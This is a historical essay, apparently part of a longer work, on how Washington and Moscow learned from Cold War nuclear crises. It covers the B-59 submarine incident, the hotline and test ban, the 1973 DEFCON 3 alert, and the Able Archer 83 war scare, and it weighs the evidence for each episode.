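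The best-known near miss of the day is the hardest to verify. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes and was dropping small explosive charges to make the submarines surface. Temperatures on board reached 50°C, and the crews could not reliably contact Moscow, so they followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. One of the submarines, B-59, surfaced that night with exhausted batteries, and American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired cannon past it.

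The account of what happened next comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who spoke to a researcher in 2012. Ketov said B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway from the conning tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

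Ketov commanded a different submarine. The National Security Archive (2022) notes that Vadim Orlov, the B-59 officer who first told the story to a journalist in the 1990s, did not witness the exchange on the conning tower either. Savitsky had died by then, which left Arkhipov as the remaining witness. In his 1997 speech, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo or any part he played in stopping it. He did say that a captain in that position could have dived on instinct and never learned whether the planes were attacking him.

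Savitsky probably did panic for a moment. Blanton offered reporters the larger claim, that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as a sound bite in 2002, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That claim holds only if the captain would have gone through with the launch and Washington would have answered with a nuclear attack, and nobody can know either.

The evidence for the tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, is much firmer. The Soviets had nearly a hundred of them in Cuba. When General Anatoly Gribkov mentioned them at a 1992 conference in Havana, McNamara interrupted the interpreter to make sure he had heard correctly. Some scholars doubted Gribkov, but Soviet deployment plans later showed more of the weapons than he had described. Vanity Fair reports that at dawn on 27 October, Soviet troops moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the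 American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

American troops invading Cuba could therefore have faced nuclear weapons that their commanders did not know were there. Khrushchev's order not to use them without permission offered some protection, but Grechko had just shown that an officer might act without permission when he could not find his superior. The danger also outlasted the thirteen days. Moscow had promised to give the tactical weapons to Castro, and Khrushchev's envoy Anastas Mikoyan did not get out of the promise until November, when he cited a Soviet law that did not exist.

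The two governments could not have learned from much of this danger in 1963. Washington did not know about the tactical weapons or B-59's torpedo, and the Soviet submarine commanders left the B-59 incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow. The US Air Force investigated Maultsby's flight, which his unit's official history calls "100 per cent successful", but had still not published its findings in 2008.

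### Kennedy's odds

Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war "between one out of three and even". The Belfer Center's *Plokhy’s New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds* quotes this as his estimate of the chance of nuclear war. The figure comes from his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who published it in 1965, after Kennedy's death. Sorensen was writing about the chance that the Soviets would go to war, which is not quite the same as the chance of nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the odds to historians judging "in hindsight". Kennedy may well have said it, but it was his impression, with no method that anyone could check.

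A document from the time gives evidence of Khrushchev's fear. According to the minutes of his meeting with Novotný two days after the withdrawal, he said twice that the United States and the Soviet Union had been on the verge of war. He had a reason to exaggerate, though, because he was explaining a retreat to an ally.

### The hotline

Slow messages were the easiest of these problems to fix. Maranzani (2013) writes in *In Case of Emergency* that one message from Khrushchev took more than twelve hours to process.

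The idea of a direct line was older than the crisis. According to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Washington proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962. Moscow proposed something similar in July, but only as part of its programme for general disarmament. On 12 December, after the crisis, the Americans proposed the line as a separate measure. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, the two sides signed on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Moscow had become willing to accept the line without the rest of its programme.

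The line connected teleprinters, not telephones, and carried typed text over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio link through Tangier carried technical messages and served as the backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side received the other's exact words and translated them itself. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters so that it could print messages in the sender's language. Each also made the code tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through the embassy in the other's capital.

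Diplomats call a hotline a confidence-building measure because it eases communication between rivals without limiting their weapons. On 27 October, a hotline would have let Kennedy ask Khrushchev which of his offers still stood. It would not have affected what Grechko or Savitsky did, and it could not have helped with Maultsby until somebody told McNamara. A line between the capitals could not have prevented most of the day's accidents, which arose between the leaders and their own forces.

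### The speech and the test ban

Ten days before the hotline signing, Kennedy spoke at American University in Washington. He said the two countries had a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war, and that a direct line could prevent dangerous "misreadings of the other's actions". He announced new test-ban talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The promise is better evidence of learning than the rest of the speech, because it restrained the American weapons programme before Moscow had signed anything.

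The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests, which both superpowers continued.

An earlier attempt to stop testing had failed. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, describes the informal halt that began in 1958 and ended when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Neither side was sure it could detect cheating, some people at home wanted to resume testing, and both governments used the talks for propaganda. From this and two other cases, McDonnell concludes that rivals cooperate more easily when neither gains an advantage over the other and when cheating is hard to hide. The 1963 treaty fits the second condition well, because a test in the atmosphere releases debris that planes like Maultsby's can collect, whereas an underground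 explosion is much easier to mistake for an earthquake.

It is hard to say how much the Cuban crisis contributed to the test ban treaty. Weil notes one recollection that Soviet negotiators had been accommodating on a test ban even during the Berlin crisis. He still thinks Cuba was a "formative event", a shock large enough to make a leader question beliefs that ordinary successes and failures leave intact. Khrushchev is a hard case for this theory, because he was impulsive and Soviet doctrine encouraged constant pressure on opponents. The timing supports Weil's view, but Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which gave him a separate reason to improve relations with Washington.

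### The lessons that Moscow and Washington did not share

Many Soviet officials concluded that they had lost because they were weaker. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalls in memoir extracts in Time that whenever someone opposed building more nuclear weapons, someone else would say, "Remember Cuba?" The usually calm deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, declared that the country would never again tolerate such humiliation. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

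Shevchenko was writing two decades later for Western readers. Moscow had so few missiles before Cuba that it already had good reason to build more, so the crisis probably strengthened a policy that would have existed anyway. Khrushchev was more cheerful in October 1962. "I am of the opinion that we won," he told Novotný, because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba. He added that imperialism was no paper tiger and could give you "a nice bite in the backside".

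The American lesson depended on the Jupiter trade staying secret. About two weeks after the crisis, the Pentagon office that Nitze headed completed a study of its lessons. The study treated Cuba as "a controlled conflict" and concluded that the Soviets had withdrawn because the United States was ready to take "serious military action". This was partly right, since Khrushchev told Novotný that he had to act fast because he expected an invasion. But the study's writers did not know about the trade, so they could not weigh the threat against the concession.

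Kennedy hid the concession from all but a few people. He told Truman that he had rejected the trade, and he misled Eisenhower too. In December the *Saturday Evening Post* carried an inside account by two of his friends. In it, an unnamed official said that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich", citing his support for swapping bases. The historian Gregg Herken, relying on letters and interviews with the family of one of the writers, found that Kennedy had pencilled in that line himself. LeMay had also compared the blockade to Munich two months earlier.

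The cover-up lasted for more than twenty-five years. Robert Kennedy's diary described the trade, but Sorensen cut those passages when he edited it for publication in 1969, and he admitted this only at the Moscow conference in 1989. By then Americans had cited the crisis for a generation as proof that pressure works. Blanton traces this use of the crisis from the "calibrated" escalation in Vietnam to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Politicians often cite a precedent for something they already want to do, so the false version of Cuba may have done more to justify these wars than to cause them. North Vietnamese hardliners saw Soviet weakness in the crisis and decided to fight harder in the South.

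### Shared and one-sided learning

Kennedy had worried about unwanted escalation since Berlin, so Cuba probably confirmed his views more than it changed them. Khrushchev's earlier beliefs are harder to establish, but he sent the missiles without a plan for failure, which suggests that he did not expect Washington to risk war over them. The evidence is clearer about what frightened both men during the crisis, because they had seen messages arrive late and officers act without orders, and Khrushchev had also seen an ally ask for nuclear war.

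After the crisis, both governments accepted that they could end up in a war neither wanted, and that their leaders needed a fast way to talk. The learning was shared, because each knew that the other had reached the same conclusion. Both had signed an agreement based on it and paid for their parts of the hotline. Khrushchev also set no further deadlines over Berlin.

After Cuba, many Americans expected the Soviets to give way under pressure, while many Soviets were determined not to give way again. These one-sided lessons were a bad combination because they could have led each side to hold out longer in another crisis.

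The hotline outlasted both leaders. An assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments exchanged twenty messages on the hotline. President Lyndon Johnson used it to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Washington was also trying to restrain Israel. When the fighting continued, Kosygin used it to warn of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that at this moment the hotline made the crisis worse. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger sent a message on it, in his words, "to keep up the pressure".

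## The 1973 alert: agreed rules meet a war in the Middle East

The hotline let Washington and Moscow talk in a crisis, but it set no rules for how to behave in one. Between 1971 and 1973 they signed four agreements with such rules. Four months after the last one, a war in the Middle East led the United States to put its nuclear forces on alert.

### What the two governments had promised

The accidents agreement of September 1971 required each government to warn the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each also had to give notice of tests in which a missile would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country. They were to send urgent messages over the hotline.

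American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years, and in March 1968 Washington proposed talks about it. Moscow did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the resulting Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals and not to aim their guns at the other's ships in mock attacks. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the two sides met every year to review the agreement. Their first meeting led to a protocol in May 1973 that also banned mock attacks on nonmilitary ships.

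The other two agreements were much broader. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Basic Principles at the same Moscow summit, promising to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and not to seek "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. On 22 June 1973 they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Under its fourth article, if a risk of nuclear conflict appears, the two governments "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974). The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) exempts alliance obligations and the right of self-defence. On the day of the signing, Nixon told his press secretary that every war starts by breaking a treaty.

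A captain knows whether his guns are pointing at a Soviet destroyer, but it is much harder to judge whether flying tanks to an ally counts as seeking unilateral advantage, or when a risk of nuclear war appears. None of the four agreements required either government to tell the other before deliberately putting its nuclear forces on alert.

Brezhnev tried to use the new understanding almost at once. On the night after the signing, he kept Nixon and Kissinger up late in California to warn them that war might break out in the Middle East unless the superpowers pushed for negotiations. Burr (2003) reports in *The October War and U.S. Policy* that Nixon agreed the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening, and that Kissinger resented the lack of notice.

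### A ceasefire with some "slippage"

On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Each superpower flew weapons to the side it backed. Kissinger, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, told the Pentagon to make the American airlift 25 per cent larger than the Soviet one, according to the OSD Historical Office's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*.

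Two weeks later Israel was winning and threatened to surround Egypt's Third Army, a force of 20,000 men beside the Suez Canal. Kissinger flew to Moscow and agreed with the Soviets on a ceasefire, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 October. He then helped to undermine it by letting the Israelis know he could accept some "slippage" in the deadline, because his messages to them had arrived four hours late. He repeated this in Tel Aviv on his way home, telling the prime minister, Golda Meir, not to expect "violent protests from Washington" if something happened overnight. Kissinger expected a few more hours of fighting, but the Israelis took his words as permission to finish surrounding the Third Army.

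Brezhnev protested over the hotline, suspecting what Kissinger had done. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, he called the two governments "guarantor-countries" of the ceasefire and said that the reason for Israel's treachery was "more obvious to you".

### The night of 24 October

On 24 October the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, asked both superpowers to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. At 9:35 that evening Ambassador Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and read him a new letter. In the letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send forces together. He wrote that if Washington would not, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

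Nixon was in the worst week of the Watergate scandal. On 20 October he had lost his attorney general in a dispute over the investigation, and members of Congress were calling for his impeachment. Kissinger had spoken to him early in the evening and found him more agitated than ever. When Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president, Haig said no. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, say Nixon was drunk. Nixon claimed in his memoirs that he had asked for a firm response, "even the shock of a military alert". James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, recalled Haig carrying the president's decisions in and out of the meeting. The telephone transcripts make both accounts hard to believe. At 10:20 Kissinger told Haig that he had not spoken to Nixon about the letter, because Nixon "would just start charging around".

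Seven unelected officials met in the White House at about 10:40. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had reasons to think the Soviets meant it. Seven of their airborne divisions were on alert, and their airlift to the Arabs had suddenly stopped, possibly because they needed the planes for troops. Kissinger suggested that Washington might tell Israel to attack the Third Army if Soviet troops arrived, but Moorer objected that this would give Moscow an excuse to intervene. When Kissinger asked, "What did we do wrong?", part of the answer was the slippage, which he had kept from Schlesinger.

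At 11:41 Moorer ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. DEFCON, or defense condition, is the American scale of military readiness. The usual level was 4, and Strategic Air Command had gone to 2 during the Cuban missile crisis. It now readied more than a thousand aircraft. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the blast doors closed at the air defence headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain. The group also moved two aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division.

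The written reply to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., almost six hours after the alert order, and warned of "incalculable consequences". A separate message sent to Sadat just before midnight may have mattered more. The Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* cites Kissinger's explanation that he wanted Egypt to withdraw its invitation to Soviet troops.

Kissinger had hoped to keep the alert from the public, and Moorer assured him he could. Schlesinger looked at Moorer in amazement, since the order meant telephoning reservists at home. By morning the alert was on the radio, where Dobrynin heard about it before Kissinger's deputy called him.

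### Moscow decides not to answer

Soviet intelligence noticed the alert quickly, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met to discuss it. Victor Israelyan, a Foreign Ministry official who was there, described the meeting twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Brezhnev was indignant. He thought the letter was mainly about acting together, and he asked how the Americans had got the idea that he was threatening them.

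This is hard to take at face value. According to the Pentagon history, Brezhnev added the threat to the draft himself, as a bluff. But he had some reason to expect a better reception for the rest of the letter. A few days earlier Nixon had told Kissinger to arrange a joint superpower settlement, and Kissinger, shocked, had ignored the instruction. *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, sent on 27 October, quoted the threat with "promptly" where the letter has "jointly". That may only be a typing error, but it removed the reference to joint action, which was the part Brezhnev cared about.

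Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to meet "mobilization with mobilization". Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, proposed calling up 50,000 to 70,000 men and occupying the Golan Heights. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko objected that sending troops would mean a confrontation with the United States. Then Brezhnev suggested not responding to the alert. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of the others were relieved to agree.

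Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, recommended a sharper answer than the one Brezhnev sent. He proposed that Moscow invoke Article IV, the consultation article, ask Washington to explain the alert and announce publicly that it had asked. He wanted above all to avoid the impression that Moscow had yielded to pressure. This would have used the article mainly as propaganda. Brezhnev's reply, preserved in Dobrynin (1973), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, mentioned neither the article nor the alert. It said that 70 Soviet observers were on their way to Cairo and would work with American ones. Kissinger was clearly pleased and admitted that he had not been completely sure Moscow would respond this way.

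The Security Council voted the same day for a UN peacekeeping force with no troops from either superpower. Kissinger then pressed Israel to let food and other non-military supplies through to the Third Army.

### A safe signal or an overreaction?

Schlesinger described the alert as a way of telling Moscow, "don't you dare do anything." Moscow sent no troops, and the two governments kept talking throughout. At his press conference on 25 October, Kissinger said the United States did not consider itself in a confrontation with the Soviet Union (JTA, *Kissinger U.S. Does Not Consider Itself in Confrontation with USSR*). The Nixon Foundation (2014) credits the administration with meeting its obligations to Israel while improving its standing with the Arabs. On this reading, experienced leaders knew how far they could go.

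In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) draw on interviews with Soviet officials to conclude that the alert was irrelevant, because Brezhnev had never intended to send troops to Egypt. They distinguish immediate deterrence, a threat meant to stop a specific move, from general deterrence, the background fear of war. Fear of war had led Soviet leaders to rule out intervention before the alert, since they worried that their troops might run into advancing Israelis or that ships might clash by accident. The same fear emboldened Washington, because American officials were so confident that Moscow did not want war that they thought they could alert their forces without causing one.

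The Politburo debate mostly supports this. Gromyko's argument was about the consequences of sending in Soviet troops, and it would have applied equally without an alert. Grechko conceded that the army was not ready, and Israelyan gives this as the main reason for the calm response. A World Congress of Peace-Loving Forces was also about to open in Moscow with more than 3,000 delegates. By Israelyan's account, the main effect of the American alert was to delay Brezhnev's speech to the congress by a day. The alert also prompted the head of the KGB to call for a Soviet mobilisation.

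However, the officials in the White House could not know any of this, and Moorer's evidence was alarming. The news agency JTA also reports that declassified CIA briefings attribute the alert to intelligence that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. If so, the alert is easier to defend, although this is not among the reasons Moorer gave that night. The stronger criticism is that the group chose a worldwide nuclear alert before sending a written reply, when it could have asked Brezhnev what he had in mind.

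Alerts were also familiar by then. Nixon had ordered a secret one in October 1969. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret it as a signal that he would do whatever it took to end the Vietnam War. Strategic Air Command flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a time, but Moscow gave Nixon no help with Vietnam. Burr and Kimball think Kissinger borrowed Nixon's tactics in 1973 and overreacted to a bluff. Alerts had become rare after Cuba, but the officials in the room had seen one do no apparent harm. That experience prepared them poorly for an alert during a real crisis, when the other side might respond.

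In *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, the historian Sergey Radchenko (2018) also blames poor judgment more than aggression, calling the episode "bad crisis management". This seems right for both sides. Brezhnev bluffed without a plan in case the bluff failed, Kissinger weakened the ceasefire he had negotiated, and the alert was safe largely because the Politburo chose not to match it.

### Why the naval agreement lasted

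Article IV required the two governments to consult when they were least willing to. To consult honestly, Kissinger would have had to discuss ceasefire violations he had encouraged, at a time when he was trying to reduce Soviet influence in the region. The two sides also read the agreements differently. Brezhnev thought they entitled Moscow to a joint role in the Middle East, and Kissinger was determined to prevent one. He later dismissed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which he had helped negotiate, as having achieved little.

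The naval agreement required less. Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, neither lost an advantage by keeping its distance, and officers at the scene could see a violation. These conditions resemble those McDonnell found in successful nuclear testing agreements. The people who followed the rules also met every year to discuss them, without having to settle anything about Egypt or Israel.

The navies did not always follow the rules of the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA). In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that Washington counted six Soviet violations in eight days and protested to the Soviet naval attaché. After two more, the head of the US Navy considered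 postponing that year's review. The agreement nevertheless outlived the Soviet Union. American and Russian delegations held their annual meeting in Washington in July 2019, according to the US Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because preventing collisions is easier than managing a war between allies. Better drafting might not have made Article IV work. The two governments could have agreed to give notice before any nuclear alert, and breaches would have been as easy to detect as a mock attack at sea. But Kissinger wanted to shock Moscow, so he would have had a strong reason to ignore such a rule that night.

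### What the two sides learned

Each government already believed before the crisis that the other feared nuclear war, so the alert did not teach them that. But each was surprised by the other's conduct. Kissinger thought Moscow was exploiting Nixon's weakness over Watergate, while Dobrynin thought the White House was staging a crisis to distract Americans from the scandal. The Pentagon history finds that the Kremlin barely understood Watergate, although Andropov was following the talk of impeachment by the end of the month.

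The superpowers changed few rules or procedures afterwards and added none about alerts. Washington had not warned its NATO allies about the alert either, and they complained. The two sides also drew different lessons. Kissinger concluded that the war had left the Soviets "defeated" and the United States in a "central position" in the Middle East. Andropov (1973), in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, warned Brezhnev on 29 October that the Americans and Israelis were dragging out the ceasefire talks to exhaust him. He thought this dangerous because "human capabilities are not limitless".

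Burr and Kimball note that after 1973 the United States did not order another major DEFCON alert until 11 September 2001. They think this was because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength, which made such threats too dangerous. If so, the change had more to do with the balance of forces than with anything leaders learned in October 1973. The Americans who ordered the alert had good reason to think it had worked, and Israelyan did not publish his account of the Politburo meeting until twenty years later.

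## Able Archer and the war scare of 1983: lessons forgotten and relearned

Every autumn, in an exercise called Able Archer, NATO staff officers rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union and its allies. But when they held it from 7 to 11 November 1983, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow thought the exercise was cover for a real attack. By then, a hotline had linked Washington and Moscow for twenty years, and the two had agreed rules on accidents and naval encounters more than ten years earlier. In a passage reproduced in Unredacted's *Former Australian Deputy Secretary of Defence on Able Archer 83* (2013), Paul Dibb calls it "sobering" that the danger could arise despite all these mechanisms.

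### The end of détente

Détente, the easing of relations that produced the agreements of the early 1970s, was failing before Ronald Reagan became president. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the US Senate never ratified SALT II, the arms treaty signed earlier that year. In 1980 President Carter signed a new directive on nuclear strategy, which Soviet military intelligence interpreted as preparation for a sudden first strike. Reagan then began a large military build-up. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Soviet planners already worried that accurate new American missiles could destroy most of their own on the ground, and now they imagined American defences stopping the rest.

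NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20. In 1989 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board studied the Soviet view of these events. According to its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II would leave them about eight minutes' warning of an attack on Moscow. The missile could not in fact reach Moscow from West Germany, because its range was 1,800 kilometres, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

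The Soviet leadership was poorly placed to judge any of this. Brezhnev died in November 1982 and was succeeded by Yuri Andropov, who as KGB chief had wanted to answer the 1973 alert with mobilisation. Andropov's kidneys failed in September 1983, and he governed from his sickbed until he died the following February. The Board believed that when time was very short, only the general secretary could order a nuclear launch.

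### RYAN

The Soviet marshals and ministers of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise attack in June 1941 and were determined not to be surprised again. The KGB responded with an intelligence programme called RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". It told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike, and planned to use a computer to help interpret them. The signs included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, museums packing up their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

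The Board describes a computer model that used 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 per cent and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the figure was 45. The Board suspected that such a figure would appeal to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but it found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model.

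In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles used the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN barely functioned in 1983. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken". The agencies did not settle on a final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, thought RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

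This is good evidence that no computer was about to recommend a nuclear war, but weaker evidence about the human side of the programme, because the KGB had been sending collection instructions to some of its foreign posts since February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said the posts had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow's own requests could therefore produce reports that alarmed it.

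### The airliner and the false alarm

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Kryuchkov told the head of the East German secret police that the Soviets had been "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a spying mission. Soviet officials came to think that Washington had engineered the incident to make sure the new missiles went to Europe. In late September Andropov wrote in *Pravda* that nobody could still have illusions that the Reagan administration would change for the better.

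Miles notes that Kryuchkov and many Russian memoirists remembered the shooting down of the airliner, rather than Able Archer, as the most dangerous episode of those years. It also led to a clear case of simple learning, when the Politburo decided on 24 November that Soviet forces would not shoot down any other foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace.

On 26 September the Soviet satellite warning system, which was about a year old, reported that American missiles were on their way. The system could give Moscow at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the report a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Petrov later said that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he had reasoned a real first strike would be much larger.

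Miles argues that commanders who seriously expected a surprise attack would have challenged Petrov. This is a fair point about the General Staff in September, but it rests on one decision, and the commanders had good reason to distrust a new warning system. It also does not show how they would have reacted if the alarm had come during a NATO nuclear exercise.

### What was different about Able Archer 83

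In Able Archer's scenario, Warsaw Pact troops invaded West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and, when these failed to stop the advance, with a much larger attack. Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters only exchanged messages, but it came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of manoeuvres that did move troops. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe for these manoeuvres, on 170 flights under radio silence.

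The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four features that set the 1983 exercise apart from earlier ones. NATO tried out new procedures and message formats for releasing nuclear weapons. Its simulated forces moved in stages from normal readiness to General Alert, whereas in earlier years they had started there. Anyone listening would have heard what resembled a real build-up to war. The Board was also told that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, objects in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) that nobody has dated this to Able Archer itself.

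According to Miles, the National Security Council did take one precaution, keeping Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise so that Moscow would see it was only a rehearsal.

The Soviet response was larger than usual. According to the Board, the Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, stopped nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, put air units on 30-minute readiness and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them. On 8 or 9 November the KGB told its posts in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

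### Perroots leaves the alert where it is

Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany were on heightened alert. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of the real American forces. Perroots said they should watch carefully but that the evidence did not justify raising it.

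The next month Perroots saw a report that the Soviet alert in Poland had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In 1985 Gordievsky defected, and his account of KGB fears worried Perroots further. In January 1989, when he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Perroots circulated a memorandum asking what might have happened if the Americans had raised their own alert. The Board began its study in response and, as Jones and colleagues report, called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

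As in 1973, an alert did little harm because the other side did not match it. Brezhnev had chosen restraint deliberately, whereas in 1983 an air force officer recommended it without knowing how much was at stake. He had no guidance on what a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise might mean.

### The case for danger and the case against

The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States might have placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". But it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge, and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation.

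British officials were alarmed earlier. By March 1984 the Joint Intelligence Committee had reviewed what some of its officers called an "unprecedented" Soviet reaction. Margaret Thatcher asked her ministers how to reduce the danger that Moscow would misread Western intentions. Jones and colleagues write that some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of using the episode to get Reagan to soften his language. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department removed every mention of Able Archer from the version of the American intelligence estimate it prepared for its NATO allies.

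The estimate itself, written in May 1984, was much calmer. It argued that a government expecting an attack would have alerted more than a few air units. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote it, later said the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans".

Miles agrees with Ermarth and adds evidence from the Warsaw Pact side. The East German and Czechoslovak files describe Able Archer as a familiar exercise, and the Czechoslovak report covers it in barely a page. When the Politburo met on 15 November, it discussed domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came up in the Politburo. One Soviet general recalled that his colleagues monitored NATO's nuclear release network every hour and believed they would recognise a real order. Another, from military intelligence, told an interviewer, "I don't understand your special interest [in] this particular exercise". Miles also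 argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, and that frightened commanders would have kept it going.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The East German defence minister's briefing dates from mid-September, so it shows what he expected from the exercise, not how anyone reacted to it. The Board reported that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by the 11th, which differs from Miles's dates. Retired generals also had little reason to tell interviewers that they had nearly panicked.

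The evidence for danger has similar problems. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive cites Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, who said in 2015 that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" a real strike was coming. Barrass replies that Rupp's claim needs "a good pinch of salt", and Rupp had earlier reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) states that aircraft "loaded with nuclear bombs" stood on alert in East Germany. Perroots's memorandum is less definite. One squadron there had asked to leave off a jamming device to balance the aircraft, and from this his analysts inferred that it was carrying an unfamiliar load of weapons. The reference to preparing nuclear weapons comes from the separate report about Poland.

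### What would settle it

Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, insists that only evidence from the Eastern bloc can settle the question, because American intelligence cannot establish what Soviet officials believed. He is right, but the files of Moscow's allies are only a partial substitute for Moscow's own. The most useful document would be the order that put the Soviet air units on alert, especially if it gave a reason. Andropov's papers from that week would also help, as would the KGB telegram Gordievsky remembered, which no archive has produced. American intercepts might show whether crews really loaded nuclear weapons, but censors have blacked out those parts of the Board's study. Jones expects the missing passages to make the episode look worse, while Barrass doubts they contain anything important.

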